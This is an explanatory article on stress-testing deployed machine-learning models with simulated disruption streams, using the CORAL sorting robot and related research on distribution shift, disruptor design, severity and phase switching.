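# Stress-testing a deployed machine-learning model with simulated disruption streams

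## What is a disruption-stream test?

A disruption-stream test measures how a temporary change in input data affects a machine-learning model's performance. The tester sends the model ordinary inputs, then inputs altered to imitate a fault or a change in the surroundings (such as a failed lamp or fog), then ordinary inputs again. This sequence is called the disruption stream. The tester records the model's performance throughout, which gives a curve over time, and most of the useful information is in the curve's shape.

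The fullest account of the method comes from work on CORAL, a sorting robot that Fraunhofer Italia Research built as an industrial demonstrator. CORAL is a robotic arm mounted over a conveyor belt. A camera photographs each coloured object as it arrives, software reduces the picture to a colour histogram (a tally of how much of each colour it contains), and a classifier estimates the probability that the object belongs in each of three boxes. If the highest probability reaches a fixed threshold, the arm places the object. If not, CORAL prompts a person at the belt to place it. Another sensor tracks the person's movements, the software infers which box they chose, and the classifier learns from the example. The person can also intervene when the arm sorts an object incorrectly.

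Blind guessing among three boxes would give each a probability of one third, so the threshold must be higher than that. Rimawi, Liotta and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling Resilience of Collaborative AI Systems*, chose 0.40 because two of the classes ended up with almost the same probability at 0.33, and training took too long at 0.50.

Rimawi, Liotta and colleagues disrupted CORAL by switching off the lamps over the belt and later switching them back on. Their earlier *CAIS-DMA* (2023) describes software that imitates this by darkening stored photographs of coloured cubes before the classifier receives them.

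### Phases and states

The stream has a steady phase (ordinary data), a disrupted phase (altered data) and a recovery phase (ordinary data again). In these experiments, the curve tracks the share of recent objects that the arm handled unaided. It begins at zero because CORAL starts out untrained and the person places every object, and it climbs as examples accumulate. When the lamps go out, the histograms change, the classifier's confidence falls and the curve drops. The person then labels the unlit objects, the classifier learns how a red cube looks in the dark, and the curve climbs again while the lamps are still off. When the light returns, the curve can drop a second time because the classifier has adjusted to darkness, and more labelling brings it back up.

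The tester sets the phase and knows exactly when it changes, but can only infer from the outputs the model's state, meaning how well it is performing at a given moment. The state may not match the phase. Late in the disrupted phase, CORAL may be sorting dark cubes without help, and early in the recovery phase, it may be asking for help with every picture even though the pictures are ordinary again.

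The CORAL papers do not always keep the two apart. The 2023 paper uses "state" both for what the software feeds in and for how the robot performs. *Green Resilience of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Rimawi's 2025 doctoral dissertation, is clearer because it uses "mode" for the feeding software and "state" for the robot. The distinction matters when a model handles the altered data without trouble. If a tester defined the disrupted stretch by the fall in the curve, that model would have no disrupted stretch, and the test would not record the best possible result.

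"Recovery" is also ambiguous. It can mean that the model adapts while the disruption lasts, as when CORAL learns to sort in the dark, or that it regains its earlier performance after ordinary data return. A model can do one without the other, and there is some reason to expect a trade-off. In the 2023 paper, Rimawi and colleagues observed that when the classifier learned from darkened images, it recovered faster in the dark but suffered a second drop once the light came back. When they kept those images out of its training, it struggled in the dark but returned to normal sooner afterwards. They gave no figures for this, and advised operators to simulate both settings before choosing one. The choice presumably depends on how long the disruption is likely to last, since learning to work in the dark is of little use if the light soon returns.

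### Frozen models, online learners and test-time adaptation

What a tester should expect from the curve depends on whether, and how, the model changes during the test.

A frozen model keeps the same parameters throughout. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes this as the traditional assumption about deployed models, which is that training ends before use begins.

An online learner updates item by item while in use, normally from correct answers that someone supplies. CORAL is a slightly unusual online learner because it receives a correct answer only when its own confidence is low or when the person notices a mistake. If it puts a dark green cube in the blue box with high confidence and nobody notices, it learns nothing from the error.

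Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained model on incoming data without correct answers (labels), using only the model's own predictions and the statistics of the current batch of inputs. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) compares three such methods on corrupted photographs, using labels only for scoring and the unadapted model as the reference. That reference is sensible because adaptation can do damage. Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, single out two dangers on long streams. Repeated updates can cause forgetting, erasing what the model learned before deployment. Early mistakes can also compound, because many of these methods treat the model's predictions as if they were labels.

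| | Steady phase | Disrupted phase | Recovery phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | Level | Falls by an amount that depends on the alteration, and stays down | Returns at once to its old level |
| Online learner | Rises, then levels off | Falls, then climbs as labelled items accumulate | May drop again before climbing |
| Test-time adaptation | Roughly level | Falls, then may improve or deteriorate further | Depends on how much the updates have overwritten |

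The frozen model's row more or less follows from the definition, if the ordinary data in the recovery phase resemble the data in the steady phase. The other two rows describe tendencies, which some learners don't follow.

Recovery can mean adapting during a disruption or regaining performance after it. A frozen model cannot adapt, so Maharana and colleagues are right in the first sense when they write that it "cannot recover" if conditions shift beyond those its training covered. But a frozen model is very hard to beat at regaining performance afterwards, because it has learned nothing during the disruption that could interfere.

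### Distribution shift and concept drift

Darkness is one example of a distribution shift, which is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it now receives. If x is an input and y is its correct answer, P(x, y) is the probability that the two occur together. A shift has occurred when P(x, y) in use differs from P(x, y) in training. Since P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x), the two main kinds of shift are a change in P(x) and a change in P(y | x).

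In the first kind the inputs change while the relation between inputs and answers, P(y | x), stays as it was. Researchers call this covariate shift. Maharana and colleagues give the example of a driving system that learned in clear weather and now meets fog or snow: a car is still a car, but it looks different. In the second kind, concept shift, the relation itself changes. Their example is a road surface whose visible features meant "safe" when dry and mean "unsafe" when wet. For CORAL the equivalent would be a decision by the plant manager that red cubes now go in the box that used to hold the blue ones. (The proportions of the classes can also shift, for instance if a batch consists mostly of red cubes.)

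The kind of shift determines which models can adapt. If someone swaps the boxes, the photographs look the same as before, so a method that uses only unlabelled photographs cannot detect the change. CORAL could detect the swap only from the person's corrections, because its classifier would remain as confident as before. Maharana and colleagues restrict their survey to covariate shift, and conclusions about test-time adaptation need further evidence before they are applied to changed relations.

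Darkness changes the inputs to CORAL's classifier, and it could also change the relation between input and correct answer. A red cube belongs in the red box whatever the lighting, but the classifier receives only a histogram. If a darkened red cube produced the same histogram as a cube of another colour in good light, the correct answer for that histogram would have changed. In *Recovery Analysis for Adaptive Learning from Non-stationary Data Streams*, Shaker and Hüllermeier (2013) expect the two kinds of change to occur together often in practice.

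Concept drift is a closely related term from research on data streams, in which items arrive one after another with no known end. Read and Žliobaitė (2022), in *Learning from Data Streams*, define it as an unforeseeable change over time in the process that generates the data. Distribution shift is a difference between two bodies of data, while drift happens along a single stream. Confusingly, concept drift in this sense includes both "real" drift, in which the relation between inputs and outputs changes, and "virtual" drift, in which only the inputs change. The definition excludes movement towards a known outcome, such as the rise in temperature from winter to summer. A disruption stream does not fit this definition perfectly, because the tester plans every change. The changes are unforeseeable only in the sense that the model receives no warning.

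### What the curve adds to a single score

A simpler way to test a model is to corrupt a set of images, run the model on them and report the percentage it gets right. For a frozen model, this is almost enough. Its accuracy on ordinary data and its accuracy on altered data together determine the whole curve, so the tester learns little more by presenting the two in sequence.

When a model changes during the test, its average accuracy can hide differences that matter to an operator. Suppose one model classifies a constant 70 per cent of the altered items correctly, while another climbs steadily from 40 per cent to 100. Both average 70, but an operator who expects short disruptions should prefer the first, and one who expects long disruptions should prefer the second. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) finds the same problem in research on streaming and continual learning, where most evaluations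 report aggregates such as average accuracy, which do not show how quickly or how stably a model adapts. Reducing the performance curve to a single total does not help much either. The usual total is the area of lost performance, and according to *Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment* (2026), the longest or deepest stage dominates it.

A score on corrupted data also cannot capture after-effects, because the scoring stops before they appear. *AcTTA* (2026), which proposes a new method of test-time adaptation, observes that work in the area typically measures success only by accuracy on the shifted data, although accumulated updates can gradually overwrite what the model learned in training. It recommends checking the original competence as well. *SloMo-Fast* (2025) reaches a similar position through a practical example, a driving system that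 goes from day to night and back to day. The recovery phase adds the return to daylight, which the vehicle will meet every morning but a test that runs in one direction omits.

A disruption-stream test gives more information than scoring a fixed set of images, but it also requires the tester to make and justify more choices. This is because the results of a model that changes during the test depend on the order of the items and on how long the model spends in each phase.

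### Where the method comes from

The shape of the curve comes from engineering, where it describes, for example, road networks after an earthquake. In *A Generic Quantitative Approach to Resilience*, Henry and Ramirez-Marquez (2010) described how a disruptive event moves a system from a stable original state to a disrupted state, and how a response then brings it to a stable recovered state. They defined resilience as the performance regained divided by the performance lost. If the usable share of a road network falls from 100 per cent to 60 and repairs bring it up to 90, the network has regained 30 of the 40 points it lost, so its resilience is 75 per cent. By this definition, a system whose performance never falls has no resilience. They treat its robustness as a different property. Their later paper, *Generic metrics and quantitative approaches for system resilience* (2012), analyses resilience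 as a function of time, and the CORAL researchers built their model on it.

Data-stream research developed a similar method independently. Shaker and Hüllermeier wanted to know how well learning algorithms cope with concept drift. A performance curve alone could not tell them, because it doesn't show how good the performance could have been. Their recovery analysis therefore also runs the same learner on undisturbed streams to provide a reference curve. In their example, the learner predicted rain from daily weather measurements, and the stream gradually changed until the correct answers were all reversed. It never changed back. Recovery here means only adaptation to the new conditions, whereas in the road example people repair the damage and the old conditions return. A disruption stream with a recovery phase tests for both kinds of recovery.

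A third precedent is chaos engineering, the practice of deliberately causing faults in running software to see whether the service survives. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) describes how Netflix does it. Engineers first define the steady state as a measurable output, such as the number of users who start a video each second. They then make a component fail for a small group of users and compare that group's output with a control group's. The steady phase of a disruption stream similarly establishes a baseline before anything goes wrong. Netflix engineers hope to see no difference between the groups, whereas someone testing an online learner usually expects performance to fall and wants to know what happens afterwards. Netflix also experiments on its live service, but a simulated disruption stream can run entirely on stored data.

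CAIS-DMA, the 2023 tool for CORAL and similar systems, brought the parts together under their present names. Rimawi and colleagues cite Henry and Ramirez-Marquez but neither the data-stream work nor Netflix's, so they probably arrived at the similarities to those two independently. They designed the tool mainly to recommend whether a disrupted robot's arm or a person should act at each step, weighing recovery time against energy use. They needed a simulator to try out these recommendations without tying up the robot, and that simulator contains the parts of the disruption-stream test. An adapter puts stored data into the format the model requires. A disruptor imitates the effect of an event by altering the data, not the system itself. A data feeder sends the items to the model one at a time, first without the disruptor, then with it, then without it again. The adapter also attaches the correct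 answer to every item, and the simulator uses this answer in place of a response from the person at the belt, so the simulated person never puts a cube in the wrong box.

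## How is a simulated disruption designed?

To simulate a disruption with CAIS-DMA, the tester first collects data from the working system. Rimawi and colleagues photographed coloured cubes with the camera above CORAL's belt and stored the correct box with each picture. In his dissertation, Rimawi adds the running time, carbon emissions and human effort of each action, so that the simulation can assign realistic values to the arm and the person.

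The adapter then converts each picture into the classifier's format, which in Rimawi's example is a record with a title, an image encoded as text and an integer for the class. The disruptor alters the image but leaves the label and the record's structure unchanged. The data feeder controls when the altered version is sent. A tester can move to another robot by writing a new adapter, or imitate another fault by writing a new disruptor, without changing the rest of the simulator.

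The disruptor alters only the pictures, so CORAL's classifier, confidence threshold and learning rule stay the same throughout. The tester can therefore repeat an identical disruption a hundred times and attribute the fall in performance to the altered pictures. However, the simulated event has only the effects written into the filter. If the lamps over a real belt fail, the software that separates a cube from its background may fail too, and the classifier may receive no picture at all. A filter applied to pictures of cubes that the software has already found does not simulate this failure.

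Using the stored label in place of the human teacher makes the test easy to run, but it also leaves out any effect the disruption might have on the teacher, who works beside the same belt.

### How the CORAL team chose its disruptions

Rimawi chose the disruptions through a risk assessment. He listed CORAL's components and their dependencies, then rated the importance of each component's confidentiality (outsiders cannot read its data), integrity (nobody alters its data) and availability (it keeps working) as high, medium or low. CORAL's manager verified the ratings.

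| Component | Depends on | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lights | – | Medium | Medium | High |
| Colour camera | Lights | Medium | Medium | High |
| Object detector | Colour camera, conveyor belt | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Classifier | Object detector, skeleton tracker | Medium | Medium | High |
| Depth sensor | Human | Low | Medium | High |
| Robot controller | Classifier, depth sensor, robot, conveyor belt, skeleton tracker | Medium | High | High |
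| Robot | Robot controller | Low | High | High |
| Conveyor belt | Robot controller | Low | Medium | High |
| Skeleton tracker | Depth sensor, human | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Human | Classifier, skeleton tracker | Low | Medium | Medium |

He then matched the components to threat categories based on the annual report of the European Union's cybersecurity agency: human error, failures of outside suppliers, malicious actions, system failures and natural phenomena.

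Rimawi started from the classifier because its highest probability decides whether the arm or the person acts, even though only the robot and its controller had two high ratings. He then followed the dependencies backwards through the object detector and the camera to the lamps, which gave him two disruptions. In the first, a system failure, the lamps go out and the pictures darken. He imitated this with a darkness filter. In the second, a malicious action, someone tampers with the images on their way from the detector to the classifier. He imitated this with histogram equalisation, a standard operation that spreads out the brightness values in a picture.

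This is a sensible way to find disruptions that matter to the model, but it doesn't show how common they are, because the ratings describe how critical a component is, not how often it fails. The table also shows that the classifier depends on the skeleton tracker, which neither disruption affects. The tracker reports which box the person chose, so a fault there would give the classifier good pictures with wrong labels.

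### What the two filters do to a histogram

Suppose a photograph of a red cube has ten pixels, and the camera measures the red and green in each pixel on a scale from 0 (none) to 7 (the maximum). The table shows how many pixels are at each level before and after each filter. All the numbers are invented.

| Level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, original | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
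| Green, original | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red, half the light | 0 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Green, half the light | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red, equalised | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Green, equalised | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The darkness filter here halves every value and rounds down, so red values of 4, 5 and 6 become 2, 2 and 3. The cube still contains more red than green, so a person could sort it and a classifier could learn to. But a classifier that has learned to associate red cubes with red values of 4 to 6 no longer receives any red values in that range. The filter also permanently removes some detail, because pixels at levels 4 and 5 now share level 2. Rimawi and colleagues can set their filter anywhere from slight dimming to complete darkness, where every pixel of every cube falls to level 0 and no amount of labelling could teach the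 classifier to tell the cubes apart.

Equalisation replaces each level with 7 times the share of pixels at or below it, rounded to the nearest whole number. In the red row, 20 per cent of the pixels are at or below level 4, which gives 1.4 and therefore level 1. The share is 60 per cent for level 5, which gives level 4, and 100 per cent for level 6, which gives level 7. The green row has the same shares at lower levels, so equalisation makes it identical to the red row and removes the evidence that the cube is red.

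A red cube changes colour when the software equalises each colour separately. If the software equalises overall brightness and preserves the hue, the cube stays red and the damage is much smaller. Anyone who wants to repeat a test therefore needs the filter's formula, because its name doesn't define the disruptor.

In Rimawi's simulations, equalisation disrupted CORAL less than darkness did. This difference depends on how strong each filter was, so it does not show that CORAL withstands tampering better than lamp failure. An attacker who knew the classifier would also have little reason to settle for an off-the-shelf contrast filter.

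### The main families of disruptor

Darkness is one of several disruptions that imitate sensor degradation. Each affected item stays in the stream, but its measurements are changed to those a failing sensor would have produced. *Resilient Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) uses very simple versions, such as adding a constant offset to one sensor in a water network or multiplying every value in a stream of forest data by 0.9. Other common choices are blur, random noise and a reading that stays stuck at its last value.

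Missing and mis-scaled values imitate failures in storage or transmission. A disruptor can blank out a field, or convert it to the wrong unit so that a temperature of 20 degrees Celsius arrives as 68. *How Data Quality Affects Machine Learning Models for Credit Risk Assessment* (2025) corrupts tables of customer data by blanking out entries, replacing them with random draws from the column's normal range, or inserting outliers of three to five standard deviations. A tester must also decide which entries to corrupt. *CURED* (2026), a tool for injecting errors into tables, describes every error by its type, rate and mechanism (what the error depends on). For example, a thermometer might lose readings at random, mostly when the humidity is high, or mostly when the temperature itself is high. The last case is especially difficult for a model because the missing readings are the ones that would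 reveal the problem.

Wrong labels imitate a careless teacher or a faulty record. The disruptor leaves the inputs alone and swaps some of the answers.

A disruptor can easily change class proportions by dropping items, but a class's share falls by less than the fraction of its items dropped, because the stream also gets shorter. If a class makes up a share s of the stream and the disruptor drops its items with probability p, its new share is s(1 − p)/(1 − sp). Dropping half the items of a class that makes up 50 per cent of the stream reduces its share to 33 per cent. To reach 25 per cent, the disruptor must drop two thirds of them. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) specifies the resulting share instead of the drop probability, cutting a class's share to half or a fifth of its original value.

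The last family changes the relation between inputs and labels. With two classes, the disruptor can swap the labels. With K classes numbered from 0, it can shift them cyclically, so that the new label is (old label + 1) mod K. For CORAL, red cubes would go in the green box, green cubes in the blue box and blue cubes in the red box. A frozen classifier that was always right would now always be wrong, with the same confidence as before. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler version that gives every item of one class the label of another, so one class disappears and another grows. A cyclic shift keeps all the classes and, if they were equally common, their proportions, so it isolates the change in the relation more cleanly.

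The choice of family largely determines which methods can detect the disruption. Cerqueira and colleagues injected changes into seven real datasets, with 50 randomised trials for each dataset and type of change, and tested 14 drift detection methods. They scored each method with F1, a number from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed changes and false alarms. A detector that monitors only the inputs scored 0.98 when they abruptly shuffled the order of the input columns, but 0 when they swapped labels or thinned out a class. The best detector for abrupt label swaps, which monitors the classifier's errors, scored only 0.37. A tester who applied only filters on the inputs could therefore greatly overestimate the first detector.

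### What counts as the right answer

A disruptor can change an item so much that its old label no longer applies. *Automatically detecting data drift in machine learning classifiers* (2021) identifies this as a difficulty in simulating drift and suggests using transformations that are known to preserve the label. Whether a transformation preserves the label depends on the task. Turning a photograph upside down doesn't change the colour of a red cube, but it turns a handwritten 6 into a 9. Darkness preserves the label in one sense, since an unlit red cube still belongs in the red box. But a completely dark picture doesn't show the cube's colour, so the test measures guessing.

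Wrong labels and a changed relation can produce exactly the same data. Suppose that from item 500 onwards every red cube is labelled "green box". The model should learn the new label if the plant manager has changed the rule, but ignore it if the skeleton tracker is faulty. The tester distinguishes the two cases by choosing which label to use for scoring. A model that adapts quickly does well when scored against the new label and badly when scored against the original one.

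In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction for inputs. They define corruption as an upstream fault that changes the observed inputs but not the relation the model should learn, so adapting to it is "an error rather ...". They built a stream of flight data with this kind of corruption and tested a policy that could undo harmful retraining. The policy undid some retraining but scored worse overall than policies that simply retrained.

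Their definition also fits CORAL badly. A failed lamp is an upstream fault, but learning to sort in the dark is useful while the lamp is out. Whether adaptation is an error seems to depend on how long the fault lasts and how much information the altered inputs still carry. In the flight stream the corruption never ended, which may partly explain why retraining helped.

For these reasons, it helps if the disruptor keeps two labels for each item, one for teaching and one for scoring, so that it can disrupt the teacher separately from the camera. In CAIS-DMA the two labels are always the same, so the simulated person sorts perfectly even in total darkness. The sketch below dims the picture and optionally makes the teacher choose a wrong box some of the time.

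```
function darken(item, severity, teacher_error):
    # severity: 0 = full light, 1 = no light
    new = copy(item)                     # keep the stored original
    for each colour value v in new.image:
        v = round_down(v * (1 - severity))
    new.scoring_label  = item.label      # a red cube is still red
    new.teaching_label = item.label
    if random_number(0, 1) < teacher_error:
        new.teaching_label = any_other_box(item.label)
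    return new
```

The disruptor works on a copy of each image because the recovery phase needs the originals. A shifted-label disruptor would leave the image unchanged. It would change both labels to simulate a changed rule, or only the teaching label to simulate a faulty teacher. Real teachers may also answer late or not at all, which the tester can imitate by delaying or withholding the teaching label.

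### Setting the severity

Severity has at least two parts: the share of items or entries that the disruptor alters, and how much it alters each one. *Quality Assessment of Tabular Data using Large Language Models and Code Generation* (2025) varies the share, injecting typing errors, missing values, swapped cells and random noise into 10, 20 and 30 per cent of a table's cells. The darkness filter is applied to every picture, and only its strength varies.

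The effect of a simulated disruption can depend on which inputs it alters. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) ranks the input columns by how much information they carry about the answer, then shuffles values among columns in either the top or the bottom quarter of the ranking. Shuffling the uninformative columns should do little harm to a model that has learned to ignore them.

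Testing at a single severity doesn't show how a model's performance changes as the disruption gets worse. Rahal, Ahmed and Samuelsson (2023), in *Machine Learning Data Suitability and Performance Testing Using Fault Injection Testing Framework*, raised the severity in steps. Their framework, FIUL-Data, applies one fault at a time, uses faults that experts in the field expect, and tunes the models before introducing any faults. They tested it on models that predict how long short synthetic strands of genetic material take to pass through a chromatography column, a device that separates chemical mixtures. One dataset had 876 measurements from 11-minute runs, and the other had 870 from 44-minute runs, which are more sensitive to small changes in the experiment.

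In the first experiment, they set aside a fifth of the data for testing and removed the training data in steps of 10 per cent until only a tenth remained. They compared gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, with support vector regression, which fits a smooth function to the data. They scored both models by R², the share of the variation in the outcome that the predictions account for. On the 11-minute data, gradient boosting stayed between 0.80 and 0.82 throughout, while support vector regression was steady until 60 per cent of the training data had been removed, then fell to 0.74. On the noisier 44-minute data, both models peaked above 0.9 and began to decline after losing about 70 per cent. A single test with 50 per cent removed would have missed these declines.

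Rahal and colleagues also removed one class of compound, those that had lost sulphur atoms, again in steps of 10 per cent. This time performance often improved. On the 11-minute data, gradient boosting's R² ranged from 0.86 to 0.98 and was highest when only 30 per cent of the class remained. They conclude that the models do better with less of it. However, they kept the same proportion of the class in the training and test data, so they apparently removed the same compounds from the test set too. Some of the improvement may therefore only mean that the test became easier, which is a risk with any disruptor that drops items.

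They also recommend mean squared error as the measure most sensitive to damage. On a fixed test set, mean squared error is proportional to 1 − R², so it adds no information to R². It does make the change easier to see, because a fall in R² from 0.92 to 0.84 doubles the error.

FIUL-Data damages training data before a model goes into use, so it has no phases and cannot show recovery. Its stepwise approach also works for a disruption stream, though. A tester could run a frozen copy of CORAL's trained classifier on pictures darkened to different degrees. Suppose it sorts 98 per cent correctly in full light, 95 per cent at severity 0.3, 70 per cent at 0.5 and 34 per cent at 0.8. The informative settings lie between 0.3, where there is little to recover from, and 0.8, where accuracy is close to chance for three boxes. The tester should use the same settings for every model compared, because adjusting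 the severity until every model loses the same accuracy would hide differences in robustness.

Fixing the severity in advance also keeps researchers from picking the setting that gives the most attractive result. Sadeghian and colleagues wrote down conditions that each disrupted stream had to meet before they compared policies on it. A frozen model's accuracy had to drop at the recorded start of the disruption. They also prepared a blatant version of their corruption, which replaces every input with a random value from its usual range, and a subtle version, which changes the units of some entries and blanks out others. An automatic data-quality check had to catch at least half of the blatant corruption and at most a tenth of the subtle corruption. If a stream failed, they adjusted it before using it. The two versions test different defences, since a system can reject data it detects as faulty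 but has to cope with the rest.

### Random and worst-case changes

Most disruptors choose which data to disrupt at random, which is easy to program and repeat. Real faults are rarely so random. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption*, examined 398 public census tables with more than 1,100 incomplete columns and tried to predict from the other columns where the gaps would be. In 91 per cent of the incomplete columns, the gaps followed patterns that could be predicted with an F1 above 0.9.

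The Savage system searches for the pattern of data errors that most harms a model's performance. It picks a column whose values determine which rows to corrupt, then tunes the affected range and the probability of an error. To measure the harm, it retrains the whole model on the corrupted data and tests it on clean data. It keeps the most harmful patterns, extends them with another column and repeats the process until the harm stops growing. The user can cap the share of corrupted rows and exclude implausible patterns.

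Worst-case errors hurt performance much more than random ones. For logistic regression, a simple classifier, Zhu and colleagues measured the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. With 10 per cent of the data corrupted, this chance was 0.85 after the worst of 100 random corruptions and 0.58 after Savage's pattern. At 50 per cent, the random figure was still 0.85, while Savage's fell to 0.42.

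Savage also did far more damage than error patterns designed by hand. On a diabetes dataset with 905 rows, a model trained on clean data had an F1 of 0.95. In an earlier benchmark, hand-designed patterns of missing values lowered this to 0.87 with errors in 30 per cent of the rows. Savage lowered it to 0.36. At a budget of 10 per cent, the pattern it found deleted values for people who had diabetes but no family history of it and at most two pregnancies. Zhu and colleagues call such patterns realistic because missing data often depend on the outcome, which is true in general but doesn't make this particular combination likely. A worst-case test gives a floor for performance within the chosen limits, and a random test gives an idea of what to expect if faults strike at random, but neither predicts what will actually happen.

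Savage corrupts only the training data. This restriction matters less for online learners, because everything they receive in the disrupted phase is training data. Computation is a bigger obstacle, because each candidate pattern would require replaying the whole stream, possibly several times if the learner's results depend on the order of the data.

Testers can also look for likely failures in unaltered data. In *Meta-learning and Data Augmentation for Stress Testing Forecasting Models*, Inácio, Cerqueira and colleagues (2024) trained a second model to predict which time series would give a forecasting model unusually large errors, based on features such as trend and seasonality. They used three collections containing almost 50,000 series. This approach avoids invented faults, but it needs enough real failures to learn from, and a factory whose lamps have never failed would have no records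 of cubes in the dark.

### Combining faults

Rahal and colleagues inject one fault at a time so that they know what caused each change in performance. *Resilient Class-Incremental Learning* combines changes in several of its streams. In the water-network stream, for example, the faulty sensor appears at the same moment as a new type of contamination. This is realistic, but if performance falls, nobody can tell how much of the fall is due to the sensor.

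Running the faults separately and then together solves this but requires more runs. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* does this with a change in class proportions and a change in the classifier's error rates. Suppose that dimming the lights lowers CORAL's accuracy by 20 percentage points, that a teacher who errs one time in ten lowers it by 5, and that the two together lower it by 40. The extra 15 points come from an interaction between the faults, which testing the camera and the teacher only separately would miss. Such an interaction is plausible because CORAL queries the teacher most often when the pictures are dark, which is when wrong answers do the most harm.

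The order of the filters matters too. In the small histogram above, equalising the half-lit cube moves its red values from levels 2 and 3 up to 4 and 7, which reverses much of the darkening. Equalising first and then halving the light leaves them at 0, 2 and 3. For CORAL, the darkness filter has to come first because light reaches the camera before an attacker can tamper with the image stream.

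## How is the stream divided into phases, and what is it compared with?

The disruptor determines how an item changes, and the data feeder controls which items it changes by switching it on for the middle phase only. In CAIS-DMA, Rimawi and colleagues split the stored data into thirds by default, so 300 pictures of cubes would provide 100 for each phase, but the tester can choose other lengths. Splitting the data also keeps each picture in a single phase. If the recovery phase reused pictures from the steady phase, a model could do well just because it had memorised them.

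```
function run_stream(items, model, disruptor, n_steady, n_disrupted):
    shuffle(items)
    for i = 1 to length(items):
        item = adapter(items[i])              # sets format and labels
        if i == n_steady + 1:
            frozen = copy(model)              # this copy never learns again
        if n_steady < i <= n_steady + n_disrupted:
            item = disruptor(item)
        guess, confidence = model.predict(item.image)
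        record("learner", i, guess == item.scoring_label)
        if i > n_steady:
            frozen_guess, _ = frozen.predict(item.image)
            record("frozen", i, frozen_guess == item.scoring_label)
        if confidence < threshold:            # CORAL asks the person
            model.learn(item.image, item.teaching_label)
```

The frozen copy is an addition to their design. It provides one of the comparisons that a tester needs to interpret the curve.

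### Fixed lengths and triggered switches

Dividing the stream into equal thirds is convenient, but a model may need much longer to learn its task than to show the effect of a disruption. If the disruption starts while performance is still improving, the tester has no stable level from which to measure the drop. If the stream ends before performance returns to its earlier level, the tester can't tell whether the model would have recovered fully. Shaker and Hüllermeier therefore advise making every stream long enough for the model's performance to level off.

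Alternatively, the model's own performance can trigger the switch. Rimawi did this in his later experiments, using the share of the last five items that CORAL handled without help. After this share first reached 100 per cent, he left the lights on for another 30 items and took the lowest share in that stretch as the acceptance threshold. Then he introduced the disruption. CORAL counted as recovered once the share had stayed at or above the threshold for 30 items in a row. Rimawi restored ordinary conditions when it recovered, or after 60 items if it had not.

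Rimawi's results don't fit this protocol very well. In the simulations with the darkness filter, the disrupted stretch averaged 115 to 138 items, depending on which rule chose between the arm and the person. The protocol would allow only about 90, even if the 30 items that confirm a recovery were added to the limit of 60. He writes that he stopped the disruption when performance recovered, so he may not have applied the limit in these runs.

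Triggered switching gives slow learners more disrupted data than fast ones. Suppose one learner recovers after 50 dark pictures and another after 110. When the light returns, the slower learner has seen more than twice as many dark pictures. If its performance then falls further than the faster learner's, it may be more prone to forgetting, or it may have had more to unlearn. Rimawi also made the final stretch as long as the disrupted one, which gives slower learners more time to return to normal.

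With fixed lengths, every learner receives the same number of pictures in each phase. But a slow learner may still be performing poorly when the light comes back, so any second drop starts from a lower level. A tester can get around this by repeating the test with several fixed lengths, such as 50, 100 and 200 dark pictures.

CORAL's trigger depends on confidence, so a classifier that confidently put dark green cubes in the blue box could end the disruption without having learned to sort them. A trigger is also a strange way to imitate a repair, because a plant manager is more likely to hurry to replace a lamp when the robot is struggling than when it is coping. Rimawi acknowledges that in other settings someone might fix the fault before recovery began or long after it was complete.

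### Gradual onset

A lamp can fail in an instant, but it can also flicker for a week first. Shaker and Hüllermeier imitate a gradual change by mixing two stationary streams, meaning streams whose underlying process stays the same throughout. For CORAL, stream A could contain ordinary pictures and stream B darkened ones. At each position t, the mixture takes its item from A with probability

λ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(4(t − t0)/w))

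and otherwise from B. Here t0 is the midpoint of the transition and w is its width. If t0 is 500 and w is 200, the exponent at item 400 is 4 × (−100)/200 = −2. Since exp(−2) is about 0.135, the probability of an ordinary picture is 1/1.135, or 0.88.

| Item | Exponent | Probability of an ordinary picture |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | −2 | 0.88 |
| 500 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 600 | 2 | 0.12 |

The transition extends beyond its nominal width. A window of 200 items centred on item 500 starts at item 400, where about one picture in eight is already dark, and ends at item 600, where about one in eight is still light. The 4 in the formula makes the slope at the midpoint exactly −1/w, so a straight line with that slope would fall from 1 to 0 in w items. Shaker and Hüllermeier tried a slow transition, with a width by their formula of about 24 per cent of the stream, a moderate one of about 10 per cent, and an instantaneous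 one.

The mixture imitates a flickering lamp better than a fading one, because every picture is either fully lit or fully dark and only the proportion of dark pictures changes. Cerqueira and colleagues call this kind of change gradual drift, as opposed to incremental drift, in which a single condition changes continuously. To imitate a fading lamp, a tester can apply the darkness filter to every picture and set its severity to (1 − λ(t)) times the maximum, so that each picture is slightly darker than the one before.

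Shaker and Hüllermeier's stream moves from A to B and stays there. To add a recovery phase, the tester needs a second transition with a later midpoint, t1. If λ0 is the probability above and λ1 is the same formula with t1 in place of t0, the probability of a disrupted item becomes

(1 − λ0(t)) · λ1(t).

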